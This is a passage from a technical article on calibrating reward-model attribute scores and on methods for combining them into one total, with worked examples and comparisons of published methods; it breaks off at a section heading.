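When the log-odds for a pair are modeled as am + b, the offset b must be zero. Swapping the two responses changes the margin from m to −m, and the probability must change from q to 1 − q. This reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the swapped pair should get −am − b. The formula gives −am + b, which is the same only when b = 0. The only parameter left to fit is a, which is equivalent to a temperature T = 1/a. Including each pair in both orders makes the fitted offset zero.

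If the data lists each pair once, in the order the rater saw it, a nonzero b measures the rater's tendency to favour the first or second response, not a property of the head. If the data always lists the chosen response first, every outcome is 1 and b grows without limit.

The symmetry also shows when a temperature is exactly the right correction. Suppose that the winner's score minus the loser's follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The margins of the losing responses are then the mirror image, with mean −μ, and dividing one density by the other gives

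$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred} \mid m)}{P(B \text{ preferred} \mid m)} = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\,m$$

The true log-odds are proportional to the margin, so T = σ²/(2μ) removes all the miscalibration. This proportionality can fail for real margins, for example if the head overrates a quirk in a few responses and their margins form a long tail.

### Why single scores stay uncalibrated

A temperature fitted on margins says nothing about a single response, because the margins leave the zero point of the scores arbitrary.

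In an example from EvalForge's model card, two responses explained what causes the seasons. The one that attributed them to the tilt of the Earth's axis scored −1.09, and the one that attributed them to the distance from the Sun scored −2.31. The margin is 1.22, and with the fitted temperature the probability that the first is preferred is 0.74. The first answer is correct, but applying the same formula to its score alone gives 0.28, which does not represent a probability.

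*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer when a reward score is used as a confidence, for instance to decide whether a response is safe to send. That layer needs different labels, such as people's yes-or-no judgements of whether single responses are correct. The offset in Platt scaling is then useful, because no symmetry forces it to be zero.

Fitting a logistic map σ(as + b) to the score s may still not be enough for a Bradley-Terry head, whose zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. If two equally good responses to different prompts score 1 and 3, a map with a = 1 and b = −2 gives them probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. No single offset b can correct both, because it shifts both scores by the same amount.

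### A straight line for ratings

For a regression head, the counterpart of Platt scaling is a straight line in rating points, a·s + b, where s is the head's score. The developer fits the line to held-out ratings by least squares. For the head from the previous section with a slope of one half, the line is 0.5s + 1.25. Raj's per-rater correction fits a line like this for each person. A line is hard to fit when the head gives nearly every response the same score, and it can't match a calibration curve that levels off at the end of the scale.

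This correction can change how we judge a reward model. Training slightly raised the mean squared error of Tang and colleagues' video model, but a straight line fitted on plenty of labels would have reduced the error to about 0.91 before training and 0.71 after it. Training had made the scores considerably more informative but also badly scaled, which the fitted line corrects.

### Isotonic regression

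Isotonic regression, introduced earlier as a way to draw the curve, can also serve as the map. It finds the function f that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - f(s_i))^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(s_i) \le f(s_j) \text{ whenever } s_i \le s_j$$

where y is the label and s the raw score or margin. It can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores, including a curve that follows the diagonal and then flattens at the top.

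Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, so it needs more labels. According to scikit-learn, which cites Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, isotonic regression performs as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 cases, but is prone to overfitting with fewer. For pairs, the number of cases is the number of human judgements, not the number of rows.

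Guo and colleagues compared the maps on many classifiers. Their most striking results are for images in 100 categories, where temperature scaling reduced one network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent and isotonic regression reduced it only to 5.0. That comparison disadvantages isotonic regression, which has to fit a separate function for each category. Their test closest to a choice between two responses used film reviews labeled positive or negative. The two methods did almost equally well there. With 872 reviews for fitting, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 6.6 to 1.65 percent and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.84.

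An isotonic fit is unreliable at its ends, and this does more harm when the fit is used to correct scores than when it is only plotted. If the rater agrees with the head on the pair with the largest margin, the fitted probability there is exactly 1, however few pairs support it. A single later disagreement at that margin then has infinite log loss. Capping the probabilities, at 0.99 for example, is a crude but adequate fix.

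Isotonic regression on margins also does not guarantee one corrected score per response, as a temperature does. Dividing every margin by T is the same as dividing every response's score by T, so each response keeps a single score. Suppose an isotonic map gives a probability of 0.62 for a margin of 1 and 0.80 for a margin of 2, which correspond to log-odds of 0.49 and 1.39. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, corrected scores would have to put A ahead of C by 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, but the map gives 1.39 for A's margin of 2 over C.

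In general, each response has a corrected score only if the map g from old margins to new ones satisfies g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). The only increasing functions that satisfy this multiply by a constant, so temperature scaling is the only increasing map on margins that always gives each response a corrected score. A developer who plans to add attributes together needs these individual scores.

Temperature scaling is a sensible default for most attribute heads trained on choices. Isotonic regression is worth trying if the calibration curve still bends by more than its confidence intervals after temperature scaling and there are several thousand labels to fit the regression.

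### What correction cannot change

Recalibration does not help a head tell good responses from bad ones. Applying a strictly increasing function f to the scores of all the responses to a prompt preserves their order, since f(r(A)) > f(r(B)) exactly when r(A) > r(B). Pairwise accuracy therefore stays the same, and picking the best of n responses on that attribute alone gives the same response as before. The same argument covers a map on margins, provided that it gives 0.5 at a margin of zero and increases with the margin.

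Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it rises in steps, so responses on the same step get the same corrected score. Breaking these ties at random will sometimes favor the response with the lower raw score. Breaking them by raw score restores the original order.

Raj proves the same result for per-rater corrections with positive slopes and checks it on PRISM. Pairwise accuracy was 0.6834 whether the correction used one line for everyone or a separate one for each rater, but the per-rater corrections reduced the loss on held-out pairs by 5.7 percent. Most of that improvement came from a minority of raters with unusual offsets, and the median change was close to zero.

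The correction helps wherever the size of a score matters. Suppose a developer accepts the head's choice when its predicted probability is at least 0.8 and sends the other pairs to people. In the worked example, the developer would accept the raw head's choice on 400 of the 1,000 pairs, but on half of those, raters agree with it only 76 percent of the time. After the temperature correction, the developer would accept its choice on about 200 pairs, with 84 percent agreement. The correction also changes training losses that use score differences and any sum of several attributes.

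Because correction keeps the scores in the same order, a developer can also train for ranking first and correct the probabilities later. In one of Guo and colleagues' networks, the loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. Stopping early to preserve calibration would have lost that improvement in accuracy.

### Replacing scores with quantiles

Two of the other methods called reward calibration also change the scores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace a response's score with its quantile among responses that a reference policy writes to the same prompt. The reference policy is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and a response y,

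$$C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r(x, z) = r(x, y))$$

where z is a random response from the reference policy. In practice they sample 100 responses per prompt and count how many score lower, with ties counting half. A quantile near the middle then has a standard error of 0.05.

To show that reward models need this treatment, they took 10 random prompts from a helpfulness dataset and scored 100 responses to each. They plotted scores against ranks and called the model calibrated if the points lay on the diagonal. For most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt.

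Their conclusion that reward models are typically miscalibrated holds only in this sense. The test involves no human judgements, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require scores to be spread evenly. A head that predicts human choices perfectly would fail the test if most responses to a prompt were about equally good and a few were much better or worse. Balashankar and colleagues also prove that the quantiles are evenly spread for any reward model if no two responses tie, so even a head that always scored the worse response higher would pass the test after the transformation.

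The quantile removes the arbitrary zero point of each prompt, which no temperature or single offset can do. It also keeps the order of the responses, so the ranking argument applies to it too. But it discards the size of the differences between scores. Suppose 100 responses to each of two prompts are scored for coherence, and the scores span 0.1 points on the first prompt and 4 points on the second. On both prompts, the best response gets a quantile near 1 and the worst a quantile near 0. Yet if the margins are calibrated, raters would prefer the best response to the worst 52 percent of the time on the first prompt and 98 percent on the second.

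The quantile transformation gives the same result after any strictly increasing change to the scores, so correcting the temperature beforehand makes no difference. This is an advantage for Balashankar and colleagues, who want to train a policy that beats the reference policy as often as possible, by any margin. They prove that the quantile is the right reward for that aim.

A developer who wants to keep the sizes of the differences could average a response's corrected probabilities of being preferred to each of the same 100 samples. The average is the chance that a rater would prefer the response to a typical one from the reference policy. In the coherence example, every response to the first prompt would get a value close to 0.5.

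### Matching leaderboard win rates

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct reward models that overrate particular language models. Their standard is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, and for models O and R the ratings imply a win rate of

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

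They compute the corresponding rate for a reward model by averaging its preference probabilities over many prompts. If that average is P̂(O), the mismatch degree is

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P}(O) - P(O)|}{\max(P(O),\, 1 - P(O))}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. To remove the mismatch, they add one constant to the scores of all of O's responses. Suppose that O's responses outscore R's by exactly 1 on every prompt but the Arena win rate is 0.40. The reward model's rate is 0.73, the mismatch is 0.55, and the constant is −1.41.

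They tested five reward models on responses from GPT-4o-mini and from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that the reward models sometimes scored above much stronger models. After adding the constant to Gemma's scores, they labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better and trained each reward model further on those labels. As a control, they did the same without the constant. The results below are average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the better and worse responses often differ only subtly and vary in style.

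| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Control | With the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The accuracies can change because the constant depends on which model wrote the response, whereas a single increasing function applied to every score would preserve their order. Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.74 points over the original models. Compared with the control, which is a fairer baseline, the gain is 0.64 points, and the Mistral model gains nothing. BTRM, which started with the smallest mismatch, ended slightly below its original accuracy.

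The correction also lowers the score of every response from the overrated model, including the ones that deserved to win. In the Skywork data, responses with emojis won 2.38 times as often as they lost before the correction, and only 0.61 times as often after it. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the method removes a bias towards style. But responses with emojis now lose more often than they win, and without human votes on those pairs it is unclear whether 0.61 is closer than 2.38 to what people prefer.

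A single constant can also hide differences between kinds of prompt. When Zhu and colleagues sorted prompts into six categories, Skywork's mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting a constant for each category raised the RM-Bench average to 72.3, compared with 71.4 for a single constant in the same experiment.

Matching win rates is a much weaker condition than calibration. If the Arena win rate is 0.40, a reward model that predicts 0.40 for every pair has a mismatch of zero, even if people overwhelmingly prefer one response in each pair. The method is also hard to apply to attributes because Arena users vote for the answer they prefer overall, so there is no win rate for correctness or verbosity.

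## Combining attribute scores into one value

To pick one of several responses, or to train a policy, a developer usually has to reduce the attribute scores to a single number, the total. The most common formula is a weighted sum,

$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

where r_k(x, y) is the score that attribute head k gives to response y for prompt x, and w_k is the weight on that attribute. A recalibration map fixes the scale of each r_k. It does not supply the weights, and it does not show that adding the scores is the right thing to do.

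### What a weighted sum assumes

An attribute's influence on the total depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so the weights mean little unless the scores are in comparable units. Units vary widely between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining how reward models work internally, reports average margins of 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM on the same pairs of responses. If the two models' scores were added with equal weights, the response with the higher Skywork-Reward score would almost always have the higher total.

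Heads within one reward model can also have different score ranges. *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) scores generated robot videos on four attributes. It gives the example of a physical-realism head with scores from 0.1 to 0.2 and a task-completion head with scores from 1 to 5. With equal weights, the largest possible realism advantage, 0.1, would not offset a task score that was 0.11 lower.

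A weighted sum also gives every extra unit of an attribute the same value. This fails for descriptive attributes, whose best score is often in the middle of the scale. No weight on verbosity can express a target such as the 2 out of 4 used in *HelpSteer2*, because a positive weight always favours the longest response and a negative weight the shortest.

Finally, the rate at which people would trade one attribute for another must not depend on the remaining attributes. Decision theorists call this preferential independence. The standard treatment is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). If there are at least three attributes and the condition holds for every group of them, then under some technical conditions a sum of separate functions, one per attribute, can represent a person's preferences. The weighted sum is the special case in which each function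 is a straight line.

No fixed weights on coherence and detail fit both correct and wrong answers, because the value of detail depends on correctness. If an answer is correct, a user might accept slightly less coherence in exchange for more detail. If it is wrong, more detail only adds misinformation, and the user would give up no coherence to get it.

### What calibration contributes

Calibration helps with the first assumption, comparable units. Suppose the overconfident correctness head from the worked example predicts a probability of 0.85 that raters will find response A more correct than response B, a margin of 1.73 in log-odds. A calibrated harmlessness head predicts a probability of 0.80 that raters will find B more harmless, a margin of 1.40 in B's favor. The developer gives both attributes a weight of 1.

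| Correctness scores | Correctness margin for A | Harmlessness margin for B | Total margin for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.73 | 1.40 | +0.33 | A |
| Divided by a temperature of 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.40 | −0.32 | B |

The correction changes which response is chosen, although each head's highest-scoring response stays the same. Overconfidence had given correctness 1.6 times the influence the developer intended.

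The choice switches to B at any temperature above 1.24. The 1,000 labels in the worked example put the temperature between about 1.4 and 1.9, so B has the higher total across the whole interval. With 200 labels, the interval would start at 1.2, slightly below the switching point, and the data would no longer be enough to tell which response has the higher total.

Many choices don't depend on the correction. If the weight on harmlessness stays at 1, A has the higher raw total whenever the weight on correctness is above 0.81, and the higher corrected total whenever it is above 1.30. The overconfidence changes the choice only when the weight on correctness is between those two values.

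Dividing the correctness scores by 1.6 has the same effect as multiplying their weight by 0.625. A developer who fits the weights to people's overall preferences will therefore get the same total with or without temperature scaling, because the fitted weight on correctness will be 1.6 times larger with scaling. Temperature scaling matters when a person sets the weights, because it gives "equal weights" a definite meaning, and when the weights will be reused after the model is retrained. If the retrained correctness head is overconfident by a factor of 2 instead of 1.6, the old weights for raw scores are wrong, but the old weights for scaled scores still apply.

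### Agreement is not importance

A preference probability measures how reliably raters pick one response over the other on an attribute, not how much the difference matters to them.

Suppose response A recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and response B the right one, but the error is subtle and only 60 percent of raters find B more correct. A is also a few words shorter, which 99 percent of raters notice. Perfectly calibrated heads would give B a correctness margin of 0.41 and A a brevity margin of 4.60. With equal weights, A's total would be 4.19 higher than B's. B would score higher only if correctness had more than 11 times the weight of brevity.

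The margin also depends on who the raters are. If pharmacists replaced them and 90 percent found B more correct, the correctness margin would rise to 2.20, even though neither response had changed. Calibration makes log-odds comparable only in the sense that a margin of 1 implies the same level of agreement among raters on every attribute.

Scores from regression heads also don't measure how much users care about each attribute. One point of verbosity and one point of correctness each cover a quarter of the *HelpSteer2* scale, but users could care much more about one than the other.

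So the weights have to come from elsewhere. A direct approach is to show people pairs of responses in which each response is better on a different attribute, and find the margins at which people choose the two equally often. If they split evenly when one response leads by 0.5 on correctness and the other leads by 2 on brevity, correctness should have four times the weight of brevity.

Alternatively, the developer can collect raters' overall choices and fit the weights by logistic regression, with the attribute margins as inputs. The weights are unreliable when attributes are strongly correlated. If the margins of two heads have a correlation of 0.94, as correctness and helpfulness ratings do in *HelpSteer2*, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.9 times as large as for uncorrelated heads, which makes it hard to determine which of the two matters more. The fitted weights also reflect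 the raters' biases, and would undervalue correctness if the raters cared as little about factual errors as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

Some systems learn the weights during training. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards for sharpness, colour fidelity, noise, composition and overall quality in this way. A softmax function keeps every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. Positive weights are reasonable for qualities that are always good, but they rule out penalising an attribute such as verbosity.

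### Fixed weights

The *HelpSteer2* formula for overall goodness uses the same weights for every prompt, with zero weight for complexity and verbosity. Because the weights are fixed, each attribute score stays in calibrated rating points, and readers can see how much each one added to the total.

Choosing weights without considering the spread of the scores loses much of this advantage. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training policies on equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM's 19 outputs, drawn from attributes such as honesty, verbosity and safety. Equal weights give two attributes equal influence only if their scores have the same spread.

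### Weights that depend on the prompt

People's priorities differ from prompt to prompt, and ArmoRM allows for this by making the weights a function of the prompt:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k(x, y)$$

To build ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues froze the network of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted the 19 attribute heads by linear regression on its saved activations, which needs only an ordinary processor. They then trained a second, smaller network, called a gating network, to set the weights.

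Zhang and colleagues, who train Bradley-Terry and regression heads on one shared network, added a gating network of the same kind to their own models and fitted it to overall choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They compared the results on RewardBench with ArmoRM and with two models from the *HelpSteer2* researchers, whose weights are tuned but fixed. (The paper prints the 340-billion-parameter model's row one column out of place. Its average is 92.0.)

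| Reward model | Parameters | Weights | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-RM | 340 billion | Fixed | 92.0 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | Depend on the prompt | 90.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger model | 8 billion | Depend on the prompt | 90.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, smaller model | 7 billion | Depend on the prompt | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-RM | 70 billion | Fixed | 88.8 |

The comparison gives little evidence for or against prompt-dependent weights, because models with fixed weights rank both first and last, and the five models also differ in size and training data. It does suggest that prompt-dependent weights can work with modest data. Zhang and colleagues' larger model matched ArmoRM with 100,000 training examples in total, while ArmoRM used about 1.6 million.

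A gating network changes only the weights, so the attribute scores keep their units. Within one prompt, the total is an ordinary weighted sum. The weights can differ between prompts, so the same correctness score can add different amounts to the total. A total of 0.5 on one prompt is therefore not equivalent to 0.5 on another, even if every head is calibrated.

The total also needs its own calibration check. If a developer put ArmoRM's typical margins of 0.02 to 0.10 into the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference probabilities would lie between about 0.505 and 0.525. ArmoRM ranks responses far more accurately than those probabilities imply, so the developer would need to divide the total by a temperature well below 1.

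Prompt-dependent weights do not remove the need for preferential independence. The weights are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the trade-off between detail and coherence is still the same for correct and incorrect answers.

### Adding log-probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a separate group from the one behind ArmoRM, transform each score before adding it. For each attribute they choose a reference response, and they call a response good on that attribute if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the probability of this is σ(r_k − r_k^ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_k^ref is the reference's score. Their total is

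$$u(x, y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\left(r_k(x, y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$$

The logarithm comes from the way developers train policies. They usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength γ, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best possible policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(u(x, y)/\gamma)$$

Wang and colleagues want the policy to favour responses in proportion to a power of their probability of being good:

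$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\gamma}$$

The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(good). With several attributes, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If raters' judgements of the attributes are independent for any given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms.

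The transformation limits how much a response can gain from one excellent score. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. With γ equal to 1, training on the raw log-odds multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

The transformed total also favours balanced responses. Wang and colleagues compare a response with a probability of 0.9 of being good on each of two attributes with one that has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. A plain sum of the raw log-odds gives both responses 4.39. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed total favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 in probability.

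The method replaces log-odds with log-probabilities, which are also meaningful units, but only if the log-odds were calibrated. Changing the weights can't correct a wrong temperature here, as it can in a weighted sum of log-odds, because the logistic function is nonlinear. If an overconfident head outputs 0.95 when the true probability is 0.84, the response looks almost certain to be good, and improving it adds little to the total.

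The earlier choice between A and B now depends on the level of each score as well as on the margins. If each response matches the reference on the attribute where it loses to the other, the temperature-corrected probability of being good on both attributes is 0.37 for A and 0.40 for B, so B wins again. Lowering the harmlessness reference by 3 log-odds makes both responses clearly harmless and changes the probabilities to 0.71 for A and 0.49 for B. A now wins because extra harmlessness adds little to the probability when a response is already clearly harmless.

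Adding log probabilities only partly solves the problem of importance. An obvious but trivial shortcoming can still lower the total a great deal, although an obvious but trivial advantage can no longer raise it much. If 99 percent of raters would find a response wordier than the reference, its brevity term is log 0.01, or −4.6, compared with −0.7 for a response as brief as the reference. That difference lowers the total more than a drop in the probability of being correct from 0.9 to 0.02 would.

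Wang and colleagues adjust the references instead of weighting the terms, because they see no clear meaning in the weighting. A lower reference makes an attribute easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the others, and the choice of references sets priorities just as weights do. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, they set both references at the median score of the starting policy's responses when picking the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

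They trained two small Bradley-Terry models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both attributes. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. This advantage appeared even when they only picked the best of several responses. In that case, they attribute it mainly to better balance between the attributes, because the policy had not moved far enough to exploit faults in the scores.

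In a test on helpfulness alone, neither half of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid function without a reference made the results worse. The worse results would be expected if the scores' zero point is arbitrary for every prompt.

### Training the heads together

Instead of combining finished heads, a developer can include the total in the training loss. Peng and colleagues do this with

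$$L = 0.6\, L_D + 0.4\, L_O$$

L_D is a Bradley-Terry loss for each head on its own attribute, and L_O is a Bradley-Terry loss for the total. The weights in the total were set by hand: 0.4 for task completion, 0.3 for the plausibility of the robot's movements, 0.2 for physical realism and 0.1 for visual quality.

The training labels come from GPT-4o, which scored about 20,000 videos on each attribute. To separate the attributes, Peng and colleagues looked for pairs of videos that differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and at most half a point on the others. Five experts then annotated 300 videos for testing.

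| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both parts, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 85.3% |
| Both parts, weighted equally | 81.7% |
| Attribute losses only | 75.1% |
| Loss for the total only | 65.4% |

Peng and colleagues say that L_O puts the heads on a "calibrated numerical scale", meaning that the scores cover comparable ranges. This is weaker than matching human judgements, and the joint loss can work against calibration because L_O depends only on each head's score multiplied by its weight. Suppose the calibrated margin between two images on visual quality is 1, and a difference of that size shifts the log-odds of the overall preference by 0.3. If the head's weight is 0.1, L_O is smallest when the margin is 3, while the attribute's own loss is smallest when it is 1. Training on both losses produces a margin between 1 and 3, which is too large to match the attribute's log-odds and, once weighted,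 falls short of the 0.3 shift in the overall preference.

The joint loss therefore produces scores that are a compromise between its terms and no longer in calibrated units. It also makes the hand-set weights harder to interpret, because a head can offset a low weight by producing larger scores. L_D adds another distortion by weighting each pair in proportion to the gap between GPT-4o's scores, much like the loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that weights pairs by strength of preference.

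The ten points of accuracy that L_O adds may outweigh this drawback, but the comparison doesn't show that a joint loss is necessary. About 40,000 of the 235,000 training pairs were included to train L_O, so the model without it may also have been trained on less data. A fairer comparison would keep the attribute losses and fit four scaling factors to overall preferences afterwards.

Peng and colleagues also report that their weights work better than equal ones. A video generator trained with their weights scored 61.9 out of 100 on their benchmark, against 58.2 for one trained with equal weights. But the benchmark combines its four scores using their weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which favors the generator trained with them.

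Zhang and colleagues' joint training has no loss for the total. They add the Bradley-Terry loss of one head, trained on overall choices, to the squared error of the attribute heads, trained on ratings:

$$L = -E\left[\log \sigma(r_0(A) - r_0(B))\right] + E\Big[\sum_k (r_k - \text{rating}_k)^2\Big]$$

where r₀ is the Bradley-Terry head's score and A is the response that the rater chose. The losses interact only through the shared network, so each head keeps its own target: log-odds for the Bradley-Terry head and rating points for the others.

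Training the attribute heads together with 40,000 overall choices made them much better at ranking. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the *HelpSteer2* ratings, attribute heads trained alone scored 66.0 on RewardBench and 52.0 on RM-Bench, while those trained with the overall choices scored 79.9 and 64.4. This test used the plain average of the attribute scores as the total, which weights verbosity as much as correctness, so better weights might have raised the benchmark scores further.

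Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that bounds the average attribute score from below:

$$\bar{r}(x, y) \ge c\, r_0(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants c and ε. The theorem assumes that the network's activations are bounded, and in that case some ε large enough always exists. The bound is informative only if ε is small and c is well above zero, and it doesn't put the two kinds of score in the same units.

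This method preserves calibrated units as long as the developer keeps the two kinds of score separate. There seems to be little reason to average them, as one variant does. Zhang and colleagues trained policies and selected responses with the Bradley-Terry head alone and with the average, and the head alone did about as well.

### Normalising within a group of responses

Many reinforcement-learning methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and reward each one relative to the rest of its group. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, apply this to each component of the reward before adding the components. If μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of component k within the group, the total for response y is

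$$A(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \frac{r_k(y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where λ_k is a hand-set weight and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The step guarantees comparable spreads without any human labels, and destroys calibrated units in the process. Suppose that four responses have correctness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and coherence scores of 3.60, 3.61, 3.62 and 3.63. Both sets become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so a coherence difference that no rater would notice counts as much as the difference between a bad answer and a perfect one.

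Correcting a head's temperature before standardizing its scores makes no difference, because dividing all the scores by 1.6 also divides their standard deviation by 1.6. With only two responses in the group, every component becomes +1 for one response and −1 for the other. A and B from the earlier example would tie, since each scores higher on one attribute.

Yu and colleagues train a small language model to decide which of six larger models to consult about a question. The components of its reward include the accuracy of the answer, its format and the number of calls to other models. The full method, which normalises each component separately, gave exactly the right answer 48.1 percent of the time on average across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 43.0 percent when they normalised the combined reward instead. Given the number of test questions, the standard error of each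 average is about one percentage point, so the gain is probably real. But the components are all automatic measurements rather than learned heads meant to match human labels, so the experiment can't show whether normalising them would damage calibration.

Yu and colleagues also give more weight to groups in which the combined reward varies more. This restores some of the difference between prompts, but it multiplies every component by the same factor, so a trivial difference in coherence still counts as much as a large one in correctness.

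One part of the reward does address preferential independence. Before normalising, Yu and colleagues set the secondary components to zero unless the answer's accuracy exceeds a threshold, so a wrong answer gets no reward for good formatting. A developer could apply the same rule to attribute heads, for example by counting detail only when predicted correctness is above 3 out of 4. This threshold needs a calibrated correctness score. If the head scores answers half a point too high, answers that raters would score just above 2.5 will pass.

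## Why calibrated attributes can still give a miscalibrated total

The total can be miscalibrated even if every attribute's calibration curve lies on the diagonal. Each curve averages over the other heads' scores, while the total depends on which scores occur together.

Suppose a reward model has two heads, one that predicts the share of raters who would call a response correct and one that predicts the share who would call it clear. For simplicity, each head gives only scores of 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common.

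| Correctness score | Clarity score | True correctness rate | True clarity rate | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer draws the correctness curve by pooling the top two rows, where the true rate averages (0.65 + 0.85)/2 = 0.75, and the bottom two, where it is 0.25. Both points are on the diagonal, as are the points for clarity, so each attribute has an ECE of zero. But the total is 0.2 too high when both scores are high and 0.1 too low when only one is, which gives it an ECE of 0.1. The signed bias doesn't reveal this error, because the predicted and true totals both average 1.0.

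A real reward model's attribute heads could fail like this if a fluent, confident style inflated both scores. Responses in that style would score high on both attributes but have each one less often than responses that scored high on that attribute alone.

The error is largest among the responses a developer would select. For one random response, the predicted total is right on average. If the developer picks the response with the highest predicted total from four random responses, that total overstates the true value by 0.11 on average. With 16 responses, the average overstatement is 0.20.

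The responses with a predicted total of 1.5 are still the best in this example, but they aren't in a stronger version of it. Suppose an attribute scored 0.75 has a true rate of 0.5 when the other attribute is also scored 0.75, and 1.0 when it isn't. Both attribute curves stay on the diagonal, but responses with a predicted total of 1.5 now have a true total of 1.0, and those with a predicted total of 1.0 have a true total of 1.25. The highest predicted total therefore goes to worse responses.

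Recalibrating each attribute separately can't help, because each is already calibrated. Recalibrating the total would work in the first version, changing 1.5 to 1.3 and 1.0 to 1.1. In the stronger version, isotonic regression would give both groups the same total, about 1.17, so the developer could no longer use it to tell them apart.

### When a weighted sum is calibrated

The total is safe if each score is correct given all the scores together. Write Y_k for a rater's judgement on attribute k. The scores are jointly calibrated if, for every attribute,

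$$E[Y_k \mid s_1, \dots, s_K] = s_k$$

The example breaks this condition in its top row, where both scores are 0.75 but the true rates are 0.65.

Now take any fixed weights and let T be the weighted sum of the scores. Among responses that share the same full set of scores, the average weighted sum of the human judgements is

$$E\Big[\sum_k w_k Y_k \,\Big|\, s_1, \dots, s_K\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, E[Y_k \mid s_1, \dots, s_K] = \sum_k w_k s_k = T$$

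Responses with a total of t can have many different sets of scores. But the average is t within each set, so it is also t over all of them:

$$E\Big[\sum_k w_k Y_k \,\Big|\, T = t\Big] = t$$

The proof doesn't require the attributes or their errors to be independent, and it allows negative weights. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives that attribute's ordinary calibration curve, so joint calibration implies calibration on each attribute.

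For one particular set of weights, the total can be calibrated even when the attributes are not, because errors in different attributes can cancel. If correctness is 0.1 too high and clarity 0.1 too low on the same responses, their unweighted sum is right. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the total 0.1 too high.

When the weights depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, calibrated attributes can still give a miscalibrated total. Suppose a correctness head is 0.1 too high on mathematics prompts and 0.1 too low on equally many writing prompts, so that the errors cancel at every score. If the gating network gives correctness a weight of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for writing, the total is 0.08 too high on mathematics prompts and 0.02 too low on writing prompts. The proof still holds if each score is also correct on average given the weights.

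Joint calibration makes the total match the sum of human judgements combined with the same weights. That sum may still not match people's overall preferences, because the weights may be wrong or a weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine the attributes.

### Products, minimums and thresholds

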